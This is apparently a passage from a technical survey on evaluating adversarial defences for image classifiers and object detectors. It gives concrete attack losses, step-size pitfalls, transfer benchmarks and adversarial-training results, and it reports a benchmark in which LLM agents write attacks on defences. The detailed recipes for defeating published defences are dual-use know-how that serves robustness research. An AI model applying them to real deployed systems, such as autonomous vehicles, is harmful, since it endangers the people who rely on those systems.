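Their work on each defence began with the paper and the source code, where they looked for the assumption that made the defence work. One defence, for example, adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. It assumes that adversarial images react to noise more strongly than clean ones. Images from standard attacks do differ from clean ones. PGD produces abnormally confident predictions, while attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Nothing forces an attacker to make either kind of image. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

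$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the list of raw class scores. The attacked image then had the scores of an ordinary clean image. The developers had claimed that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected 17% of these images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types, and none after Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise. The developers had themselves tried averaging over the noise, but with PGD's usual loss, which still produced overconfident predictions.

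The next task is to write one loss for the complete system. The loss should have the property that Tramèr and colleagues call consistency, which means that a better loss value must correspond to a more successful attack. They examined a defence that paired a classifier with one detector of adversarial images per class. If the classifier answers "cat", only the cat detector decides whether to accept the image. The defence's developers tested it with an adaptive attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier answered "cat" but the truck detector had the highest score, the attack used up its budget raising a score that did not affect the system's decision.

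Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ in advance and maximised

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m_t(x') = z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x')$$

Here $m_t$ is the classifier's margin in favour of class $t$, $\kappa$ is a small safety margin, and $h_t$ is the score of the detector for class $t$. If the target class is "cat", the attack first pushes the classifier to "cat", then works only on the cat detector. The attack runs for 100 steps on every wrong class and keeps the best result for each image. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

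TOG's vanishing loss can have a similar fault. Suppose 10,000 background candidates have an objectness of 0.01 and one candidate on a dog has 0.99. The background contributes about 100 to the loss and the dog 4.6. Pushing the background down to 0.001 removes about 90 from the loss, yet the detector still reports the dog. This matters little on an undefended detector, where the attack has budget to spare, but a defence may leave none to waste. An attacker who knows the confidence threshold could minimise this instead:

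$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_i \max(s_i - s_\tau + \kappa,\; 0)$$

where $s_i$ is the raw objectness score of candidate $i$ and $s_\tau$ is the raw score at the threshold. Candidates safely below the threshold contribute nothing, and once the loss reaches zero, no box is left.

Tramèr and colleagues also kept their attacks as simple as possible. One developer team had attacked its own defence with a sum of four loss terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Such sums are hard to optimise because one term tends to dominate the rest, and they make ordinary mistakes hard to notice. The team's PGD code, for example, left out the sign function. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake because, at one budget, the code succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another standard loss, which is an unusually large gap. Their replacement attack used ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence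 adversarial image, then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both of the defence's checks.

The way an attack fails suggests what to change. The k-Winners-Take-All defence sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD against it for 400 steps, ten times as many as its developers had used, and the loss jumped about without improving. They plotted the loss and found flat steps with sudden drops between them. The gradient at any point described only a tiny neighbourhood, so more steps would not have helped. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and 100 steps of this reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

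### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights can query the target or transfer a perturbation from another model. Tramèr and colleagues note that a query attack that uses only the final label can match a gradient attack if it runs until it stops improving. EBAD, an attack that makes detectors mislabel objects, combines both methods. It computes a perturbation on several substitute models, then refines it by querying the target for its loss. Few deployed systems would return that loss, so Winter and colleagues class the attack as grey-box.

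Transfer without queries is much less reliable. Two networks with the same architecture can end up with quite different internal features if they start training from different random weights. The best transfer attacks on classifiers typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robustness below about 50%.

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a benchmark that measures how well attacks transfer between detectors. Earlier papers had used different datasets, detectors and definitions of the perturbation budget, which made their results almost impossible to compare. The benchmark tests seven COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007. It includes only attacks that change the whole image digitally, because patches and physical objects need a different measure of perturbation size. Winter and colleagues selected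 recent attacks with public code, ran them with their default settings, and added metrics that separate location errors from class errors.

They considered including TOG, but first tried it on two implementations of YOLOv3. They computed the perturbations on the version from the TOG code and then tested the images on the version from MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors. Neither model had a defence. The figures are mAP in per cent:

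| YOLOv3 version | Clean | Untargeted | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling (ML) | Mislabelling (LL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG code (source) | 78.72 | 1.88 | 37.09 | 17.22 | 20.53 | 16.44 |
| MMDetection (transfer) | 75.84 | 59.47 | 68.15 | 66.87 | 70.24 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack cut the score of the model it was made on to almost nothing, but left the other model with 78% of its clean score. Winter and colleagues excluded TOG from the benchmark because it transferred poorly. If a developer had added a useless filter to the MMDetection model and tested it on these images, the filter would have looked like a successful defence.

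Chow and colleagues reported 0.31 mAP for the vanishing attack on YOLOv3 and VOC, far below the 17.22 for the source model here, and their fabrication and mislabelling results were also much lower. Winter and colleagues do not explain the difference in their main text. Their clean score is lower than Chow and colleagues' (78.72 instead of 83.43), so the weights or the scoring probably differed. Early stopping could also have contributed, because it leaves so little margin. This set-up fails the baseline check on an undefended detector, and an evaluator would have to resolve the discrepancy before using the set-up against a defence.

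OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion), a 2024 attack, transfers far better. It weakens the features that matter most for an object and strengthens those around them. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost in Winter and colleagues' tests. Swin is a transformer backbone, and the others are convolutional networks. Bold marks white-box results.

| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
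|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | **91.3** | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7 | **95.7** | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5 | 77.6 | **99.4** |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, kept about 65 mAP against OSFD images made on YOLOv3 and about 76 against those made on Faster R-CNN, and no other attack lowered its score by more than 5%. Winter and colleagues' figures show such resistance only in DINO, which is narrower than their conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. DETR, which is also built on a transformer, lost about 90% of its mAP, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 85.5% to images made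 on YOLOv3.

These results don't show that DINO is robust. The benchmark included no attacks computed on DINO itself, which Winter and colleagues give as part of the reason it did well. The images that hurt it most were computed on Mask R-CNN, the only source model with a backbone from the same family as DINO's, so a more similar substitute might do even more damage.

An evaluator who had tested YOLOX only with EBAD would have thought it robust. EBAD images made on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX's mAP by 12.1%, while OSFD images made on the same model reduced it by 84.3%. OSFD did this without changing any colour value by more than 7 steps, whereas EBAD could change each by up to 30.

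In their ship study, Manasut and colleagues tested TOG transfer on a larger scale. They assumed that an attacker targeting an autonomous ferry has no access to its detector but can guess that it uses a popular architecture and public training images. They trained a large and a small version of each of their three YOLO generations on every combination of three datasets, then used each of the 42 resulting models to attack all 42. Of the 1,764 pairings, 1,722 were transfer attacks. Some models scored higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which had nothing to do with a defence.

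Manasut and colleagues stress that TOG transfers between models, whereas Winter and colleagues dropped it because it transferred poorly. The most likely reason for the difference is that the models Manasut and colleagues used had more in common. Their ship detectors came from one software library and started from COCO weights, and many shared training images. The two YOLOv3 models in Winter and colleagues' benchmark came from separate code bases. Manasut and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which TOG transferred better the more the training sets overlapped. A black-box attacker who knows the target's library and training data therefore has an advantage, and an evaluator should state whether the attacker knows them.

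A failed transfer attack thus has many possible causes besides a working defence. The two models may have learned different features, the attack method may generally transfer poorly, or the image may have been resized before it reached the second model. AFOG, a 2025 attack designed for transformer-based detectors, reduced DETR to 13.23 mAP, but when Winter and colleagues returned the images to their original size, DETR scored 66.56. Transfer tests are still worth running because a successful attack refutes a claim of robustness at the budget it used, and because they can expose a masked gradient, as they did with thermometer encoding.

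### Automating the attack

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a partial answer, a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack (A³) that searches through combinations of components from existing adaptive attacks for one that suits the defence. The paper compares A³ on 24 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that runs unchanged on every model. A³ found 3.0–50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of the models and did about as well or better on the rest. A search of this kind can only combine the components it starts with, so it may fail to break a defence that requires a new kind of attack.

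Language models can in principle read a defence's code and write the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from the code of published research and 24 from a self-study course that presents known defences in clean, simple code. An AI agent received the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and was counted as breaking a defence if its attack reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the unperturbed images.

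The most successful agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). It also broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but did worse on research code, where the paper gives its success rate as 13% in some places and 17% in another. Results on the tidy course exercises were therefore a poor guide to results on research code.

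The benchmark divides the attack into four stages, which show where the Claude 3.7 agent got stuck on the 51 research defences:

| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Succeed with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterative attack | 11 |

Most failures came before any real attack began. The agent often could not make a defence's image processing differentiable. In one case it returned the sum of the input pixels, which produced a formally valid gradient but no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions it lacks.

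Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, and they note that agents' scores on a software-engineering benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Their 21% is therefore best read as a minimum for newer agents. None of the 75 defences protects an object detector. To attack one, an agent would also have to deal with NMS and several kinds of error. Still, an agent costs only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, which is cheap enough to try on any defence with public code. If the agent breaks the defence, the evaluator can confirm the result by running the defended model on the attacked images. If it fails, its code may be at fault, so somebody still has to check how far it got.

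## Attacking adversarially trained detectors

Basic adversarial training changes only a detector's weights. It adds no filter, encoding or randomness that would interfere with the gradient, so an attack needs neither BPDA nor EOT. A defence-aware attack therefore starts by computing perturbations on the retrained weights instead of reusing images made on the old ones. The evaluator still has to choose the loss, step size and number of steps, and these choices can greatly change the result. In one case, a smaller step size cut a detector's AP50 from 41.5 to 0.7.

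### What the detector trains on

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector, $y$ holds the true boxes and labels of image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can find the true maximum, so developers settle for a few gradient steps. Each step costs an extra gradient calculation, and a ten-step attack adds ten of them to every update of the weights. Many developers therefore train on cheap attacks, and a detector trained on a weak attack may resist only that attack.

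Because a detector's loss is a sum, most of the published methods differ in which part of it they attack during training.

Zhang and Wang, who introduced MTD (multi-task domain training) in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the gradients of the class loss and the box loss often point in different directions. When the two gradients for a colour value are opposite and about equally strong, their sum gives a nearly arbitrary direction. MTD therefore uses them separately. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the class gradient to make one image, and one step along the box gradient to make another. The detector trains on whichever image has the higher total loss.

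CWAT, a 2021 method, trains detectors on the class-wise attack, which keeps common classes from dominating the summed loss. It weights each object's loss according to how many objects of its class the image contains (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*).

Neither method attacks objectness as a separate term. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) adds an objectness attack for YOLOv4. Its method makes three one-step adversarial images, one from each of the objectness, box and class losses, and picks the one with the highest total loss. The detector then trains on that image and on the clean original.

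RobustDet changes the architecture as well. Its developers, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, argue that clean and attacked images pull shared weights in conflicting directions. They point to the cost of MTD, which lowered SSD's clean score on VOC from 77.5 to 48.0. RobustDet therefore gives its layers several sets of convolution kernels (the small grids of weights that a layer slides across the image). A separate network, the adversarial image discriminator, examines the image first and outputs a list of proportions $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. Each of these layers then uses the mixture

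$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

Clean and attacked images can thus pass through what are effectively two different detectors. Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet scored 75.4 mAP on clean VOC images and 41.5 under a 20-step PGD attack on the class loss. They listed MTD at 29.1 and CWAT at 22.4 under the same type of attack. RobustDet seemed to have gained forty points of robustness while losing two points of clean accuracy, whereas the other methods had lost 25 to 30 points of clean accuracy and gained less robustness.

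RobustDet's developers recognised that an attacker might target the discriminator, and trained it to keep its outputs for clean and attacked images well apart. Without this extra training, RobustDet scored 37.3 instead of 41.5. They also varied the number of PGD steps from one to twenty, and the detector remained robust each time.

### How a smaller step broke RobustDet

Li and colleagues tested all these methods except Choi and Tian's under the same conditions. They used the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007, a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and 20 steps of PGD with full knowledge of the defended detector. Each attack raised one of three losses: the class loss, the box loss, or CWAT's class-weighted sum of both. Earlier papers had used a step size of $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues tried $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $\varepsilon/10$, and found that $\varepsilon/4$ was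 the most damaging.

They trained their own MTD and CWAT models, along with a plain version that attacks the unweighted sum of the losses. For RobustDet, which they call AARD, they used the developers' released code and weights and changed only the step size. The table gives AP50. The models in the last three rows started from a backbone already adversarially trained as an image classifier.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, class loss | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, class loss | Faster R-CNN, box loss | Faster R-CNN, weighted sum |
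|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| MTD, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
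| CWAT, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

RobustDet's score fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the undefended SSD's 1.3. The box-loss attack reduced it to 3.9 and the weighted attack to 1.0. Since the budget, code and weights were unchanged, these figures refute the original claim. The differences between MTD, CWAT and plain training also shrank to a point or two, so the special choice of loss in MTD or CWAT added almost nothing over training against attacks on the ordinary sum of losses.

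A PGD step of $\varepsilon$ is too coarse because, starting from the clean image, the attack can only change each colour value by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$, however many steps it takes. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, for example, the first step changes a value by +8 or −8. From +8, a positive gradient would take the change to +16, which the projection clips back to +8, and a negative gradient returns it to 0. From 0, the next step takes it to +8 or −8 again. With a step of 2, the change can be any of nine values: −8, −6, −4 and so on up to +8.

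Suppose the loss is highest when this value has changed by +3. With a step of 8, the attack alternates between 0 and +8 and never gets closer than 3 to the best value. With a step of 2, it moves to +2, then +4, then back to +2, staying within 1 of the best value. With the larger step, 270,000 values in a 300 × 300 colour image jump back and forth at the same time, so each step produces an image very different from the one used to compute the gradient.

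A random start helps only briefly. A value that starts at −3 can move to +5 and back, but once the projection clips it to an edge, it can only be −8, 0 or +8 from then on. Extra steps don't add values in between, which explains why RobustDet could pass its developers' tests with different numbers of steps and still be vulnerable.

A coarse grid alone doesn't explain a fall from 41.5 to 0.7, because ordinary detectors fail under coarse attacks too. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to the discriminator, which they found works only on large perturbations. With a step size of $\varepsilon$, the first step moves almost every colour value by the full 8. The discriminator classifies the image as attacked, the layers switch to the kernels trained on such images, and all later gradients come from those kernels. With a step size of 2, the image is still close to the original after one step. The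 discriminator probably still classifies it as clean, so the gradient shows how to fool the kernels for clean images. The gradient also passes through the discriminator, so later steps can keep the discriminator's output where it does the most harm.

Li and colleagues' main results are stronger evidence for the collapse than for this explanation of it. An evaluator of a similar defence can test the explanation by recording the proportions $\pi_i$ after every step. If they stay near their clean values while mAP falls, the attack has bypassed the discriminator. The evaluator can then fix the proportions at their values for heavily attacked images and repeat the attack, which shows how robust those kernels are on their own. If small steps had failed to break RobustDet, the next attempt could have added a loss term that penalises moving the discriminator's output away from its clean value.

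### What survived

Detectors trained with plain adversarial training, MTD or CWAT all kept around 20 AP50 under the class-loss attack, while undefended detectors kept almost none. Their robustness comes from adversarial training itself, as it did for the defences that resisted Athalye and colleagues' attacks on classifiers. However, the training also lowered their AP50 on clean images by more than 20 points.

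Li and colleagues reduced this drop in clean accuracy by changing the backbone. Developers normally train a backbone to classify images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, before they build a detector on it. The earlier methods used backbones trained on clean ImageNet images and began adversarial training only on the much smaller detection dataset. Li and colleagues instead started with a ResNet-50 backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. With this backbone and plain adversarial training, Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 AP50 under the class-loss attack instead of 19.0, and 69.7 on clean images instead of 58.5. The undefended detector scores 80.4 on clean images.

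Li and colleagues found that more adversarial training on the detection dataset could not replace the robust backbone. Even with ten times as much of this training, the robustness of a model with an ordinary backbone levelled off well below 32.2. They suggest that each layer amplifies the disturbance it receives, so a robust backbone stops it from growing early on, while later layers can do little about a disturbance that is already large.

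A detector built on a robust backbone isn't necessarily robust. Their recipe used AdamW and updated the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate. At the full rate, the same backbone produced a detector with only 54.2 AP50 on clean images and 21.2 under the class-loss attack, so the later training had overwritten most of the backbone's robustness. Freezing the backbone gave 64.5 and 30.0. A published description such as "Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone" could therefore fit two detectors that differ by eleven points under the same attack, so an evaluator needs the weights or the full training recipe.

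The attack used in training can take little compute. Li and colleagues used FreeAT, which runs through each batch of images several times and uses every gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. With four passes per batch, it took about as much compute as ordinary training and gave 32.2 AP50 under the class-loss attack, compared with 32.4 for training with a full ten-step PGD attack. FreeAT updates its perturbation in steps of $\varepsilon$, the same step size that made the evaluation of RobustDet misleading, so an attack too coarse for testing can evidently still be good enough for training. The number of passes changes the balance between performance on clean images and under attack. Two passes gave 75.7 on clean images but 25.7 under attack.

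Li and colleagues compared three different detectors on COCO, using the same robust ResNet-50 backbone and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under the class-loss attack, Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 AP50, FCOS 25.2 and the transformer-based DN-DETR 27.7. Replacing the backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network that is more robust as a classifier, raised all three to about 32. The backbone therefore mattered much more than the detector.

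The backbone also matters when the attacker doesn't have the target's weights. Among these adversarially trained detectors, adversarial images computed on one model did more damage to models with the same backbone, even when the rest of the detector differed, than to models with a different backbone. Anyone who tests a robust detector by transfer should therefore match the substitute's backbone to the target's before matching other components.

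An average over all objects also hides a large gap between small and large ones. With the ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors scored only 5 to 6 points on COCO's stricter AP for small objects under the class-loss attack, compared with 22 to 27 for large ones. Small objects are also harder to detect on clean images, but an operator may care more about that score than about the mean, because a distant pedestrian is a small object. Most of the extra errors were missed objects and background reported as an object, so TOG's vanishing and fabrication goals remain relevant after adversarial training.

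### Choosing the loss for a retrained detector

In every row of Li and colleagues' table where Faster R-CNN withstands the attacks, the box-loss attack leaves AP50 at least 17 points higher than the class-loss attack does. An evaluator who ran only the box-loss attack on the plain adversarially trained version would report an AP50 of 40.3, more than twice the 19.0 that the class-loss attack leaves. The two attacks differ by only 0.1 points on the undefended detector, so the choice of loss matters much more when testing the defended one.

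The class loss is not the best choice everywhere. On the robust FCOS model on COCO, the class-weighted sum left 24.0 AP50, slightly less than the 25.2 that the class loss left. For YOLO, the class loss is close to useless. Choi and Tian attacked an undefended YOLOv4 on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car, where the model scores 80.10 mAP on clean images. These are the scores after ten PGD steps at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, calculated from the losses in mAP that they report:

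| Loss that the attack raises | mAP left |
|---|---|
| Class | 70.51 |
| Box | 69.44 |
| Sum of all three | 24.62 |
| Objectness | 24.27 |

SSD treats background as one of its classes, so an attack on its class loss can erase real objects and create false ones. In YOLO, only an attack on objectness does this directly. A class-loss attack is therefore a strong test of SSD but a very weak test of YOLO. An evaluator who moves an attack from one detector to the other should check what each detector's loss covers, because losses with the same name can cover different things.

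Choi and Tian then tested their retrained models with the two strongest losses at a budget of 4/255. The figures below are mAP under the objectness attack. COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes.

| Training images come from | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Sum of the losses | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| MTD's choice of class or box loss | 36.13 | 33.26 |
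| Objectness loss only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Worst of the three losses | 42.26 | 34.77 |

On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone helped most against objectness attacks. On COCO_traffic, the choice of training loss made little difference. The adversarially trained models' scores are probably too high, because the attack also left the undefended KITTI model with 28.43 mAP, when a sound attack should bring it close to zero. The attack used ten steps of 1/255. Even at the larger budget of 8/255, where a pixel value needs eight of those steps to reach its limit from the clean image, the undefended model kept 24.27 mAP. Choi and Tian also chose their two test losses by how much each one damaged the undefended model, although training against one loss can make another the most damaging.

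### Rewriting TOG for the new weights

TOG needs fewer changes here than the RobustDet case might suggest, because its original settings already resemble Li and colleagues':

| Setting | TOG (technical report) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.031, or 7.9/255 | 8/255 |
| Step | 0.008, or 2.04/255 | 2/255 |
| Number of steps | At most 10 | 20 |
| Furthest a value can travel in total | About 20/255 | 40/255 |
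| "Correct answer" in the loss | Depends on the goal: an empty list, the detector's own output, or wrong labels | The true objects |
| Losses | One for each goal | Class, box, class-weighted sum |

TOG's step size is about a quarter of its perturbation budget, so it does not have the step-size fault that protected RobustDet. Its weaknesses against a retrained detector are that it takes few steps, starts only once from the clean image, stops early, and may not target the easiest way to cause errors.

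One of TOG's advantages is weaker against adversarially trained detectors because they are much less confident. On a detection with 0.99 confidence, the empty-list target gives a slope 99 times as large as the loss on the right answer does. Dong and colleagues found that the boxes from an MTD-trained SSD had confidences of around 0.7 on clean images. At that confidence, the slope is 0.7 with an empty list and 0.3 with the right answer, a ratio of only 2.3. An attack that simply raises the loss on the true objects therefore becomes a serious alternative to TOG, although it would be inefficient against an undefended detector.

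An evaluator can adapt TOG to the new weights as follows:

1. Run the retrained detector on the clean images and use its output wherever TOG needs the detector's own detections. Output from the old weights would include boxes that the new detector never reports.
2. Compute every gradient on the retrained weights.
3. Run TOG's vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling losses. Then raise the loss on the true objects for each term separately and for their sum.
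4. Start at several random points within the budget, switch off early stopping, and increase the number of steps until the score stops falling.
5. Repeat with a smaller and a larger step, since the best size depends on the detector and the number of steps.
6. For each image, keep the version that harms the detector most.

For a loss $L_k$ on the true objects and a random start $\delta_0^{(r)}$, each step is

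$$\delta_{t+1}^{(k,r)} = \text{Proj}\left[\delta_t^{(k,r)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L_k\big(f_{\theta_{\text{def}}}(x+\delta_t^{(k,r)}),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $\theta_{\text{def}}$ are the defended weights. For TOG's own goals, the target list of each variant replaces $y$. Vanishing and mislabelling then subtract the gradient, while fabrication adds it.

The last item in the list is less simple than it is for a classifier, where an image is either misclassified or not. AP50 ranks the boxes of all test images together, so a single image has no AP50 of its own. The evaluator needs a substitute measure for each image, such as the number of real objects that the detector still finds with the right label, with the highest score of any false box to break ties. Whichever measure is used, the mAP of the combination is a valid upper bound on robustness, because every candidate image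 lies within the budget. However, a poor measure makes the bound looser, and could even produce a combination that does less harm than the best single attack. The evaluator should therefore calculate mAP for every separate attack as well as for the combination, and report the lowest.

Running six losses from five starts each, with 50 steps per run, takes 1,500 steps per image. At the speed Chow and colleagues measured for YOLOv3-MobileNet, this would take about three days on the VOC test set. Testing every combination on 500 images first would take under eight hours, and the evaluator could then run only the most harmful ones on the full set. The smaller test should include even losses that did little damage to the undefended detector.

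### Training on attacks computed in advance

Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University trained detectors on images perturbed by TOG in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (2022). They wanted robust models for small devices with limited computing power, such as smart cameras. Their method, Quartet Adversarial Training (QUAT), uses TOG's untargeted, vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication attacks.

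The first version of QUAT divides the VOC training set into four parts, attacks each part with a different TOG variant on YOLOv3, and adds the results to the clean images, which roughly doubles the training set. The second version attacks the whole training set with all four variants at budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255 on each of three detectors (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD300), giving 36 attacked copies of the training set. During training, the program randomly replaces clean images with attacked copies, so the amount of data stays the same.

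The first version raised YOLOv3's score on attacked images by up to 17 points of mAP, and the second by more than 25 in some cases. Faster R-CNN gained around 10 to 15 points. YOLOv3-tiny, the smallest model, gained only one or two points, and its score on clean images was only 20 to 25. With the second version, the Faster R-CNN models did at least as well on clean images as before, which is unusual after adversarial training.

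These gains do not show that the retrained detectors resist white-box attacks. Canady and colleagues tested every model on the same 36 sets of attacked images, made with the same three detectors, four attacks and three budgets as the training images, so the retrained detectors had already seen the kinds of perturbation they faced in the test. The attacks also ran in TensorFlow, while the tested YOLOv3 models came from Darknet and the Faster R-CNN models from PyTorch, two other machine-learning libraries. Even the undefended models therefore faced attacks transferred from other models, and in Winter and colleagues' trial, TOG transferred poorly between two versions of YOLOv3.

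QUAT's training also departs from the min-max objective, whose inner maximum changes with the detector's weights. QUAT computes its adversarial images in advance and keeps them fixed, so the detector can learn to resist those particular perturbations while becoming vulnerable to others. This makes QUAT closer to ordinary data augmentation, which may also be why it reduced clean accuracy so little. Recomputing the TOG images on the retrained weights would take little compute and would show whether the detector resists new perturbations or only the ones it was trained on.

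Winter and colleagues also compared mixtures of training attacks. They conclude that the most robust detectors come from mixing attacks that make large changes to the image and have different objectives, such as one that affects location and one that affects meaning. Such a mixture did better than any single attack. This fits the misaligned gradients that Zhang and Wang observed, because training on one kind of error gives a detector little exposure to the others. Before citing the result as white-box robustness, a reader should confirm that the attack images used for scoring were generated against the retrained detector. If they were generated against the original detector or a substitute, the result shows only that the mixture protects better against transferred attacks.

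### Constraining the network instead

*LipSSD*, a paper from July 2026, tests TOG on an adversarially trained detector under white-box conditions and compares the result with a defence that needs no attacked images. That defence limits the detector's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

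Here $g$ is the network, $K$ is the constant, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the L2 size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If no layer magnifies a change in its input, neither does the whole network. LipSSD replaces SSD's convolutions, activation functions and most pooling layers with versions that satisfy this condition exactly or nearly. The layers that predict box coordinates remain unconstrained. A looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to regain clean accuracy, which makes the constant larger.

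The constraint limits how far the class scores can move, but it is not a certified defence, because detection also involves box matching, coordinate prediction and NMS, and the paper gives no proof for the complete detector. An evaluator therefore has to attack it like any other model. Gradient attacks should work normally, because the layers are designed to preserve the gradient's length, so it should neither vanish nor explode before it reaches the image.

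The experiments combined both defences by training SSD and SLipSSD with MTD. The table gives mAP on VOC at an L2 budget of 5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column is the lowest score in each row.

| Model | Clean | PGD, class loss | PGD, box loss | DAG | TOG fabrication | TOG vanishing | TOG mislabelling | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
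| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 15.1 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 13.2 |

On the undefended SSD, all six attacks succeed almost completely, and mislabelling is the strongest of the three TOG variants. After MTD training, mislabelling is the weakest of the six. An evaluator using only TOG on the MTD-trained SSD would have reported 32.6 mAP, more than twice the 15.1 that DAG left. Too few steps is an unlikely reason, since TOG had 50 per image and PGD had 40. The attacks' different goals are a more likely reason. TOG tries to cause the same kind of error in every candidate, whereas an attack that raises the class loss lets each object fail in whichever way is easiest, which matters once the budget is too small to cause every error.

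The paper concludes that the two defences complement each other, since SLipSSD with MTD does better than SSD with MTD on each of the four attacks that MTD does not train against, by up to 15 points. But an attacker with full knowledge would choose the most damaging attack, and the lowest score for SLipSSD with MTD is 13.2, slightly worse than the 15.1 for SSD with MTD. This gap is small enough that it could reverse with random restarts or a per-image combination of the attacks. The table supports the claim that the constraint helps against a wider range of attacks, but not that it raises the worst-case score.

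These figures cannot be compared directly with Li and colleagues' because the budgets measure different things. A perturbation with an L2 size of 5, spread evenly over the 270,000 values of an SSD300 image, changes each value by about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 16. However, an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few values and exceed 8/255 there, so each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. A defence designed for one budget therefore needs a separate test under the other.

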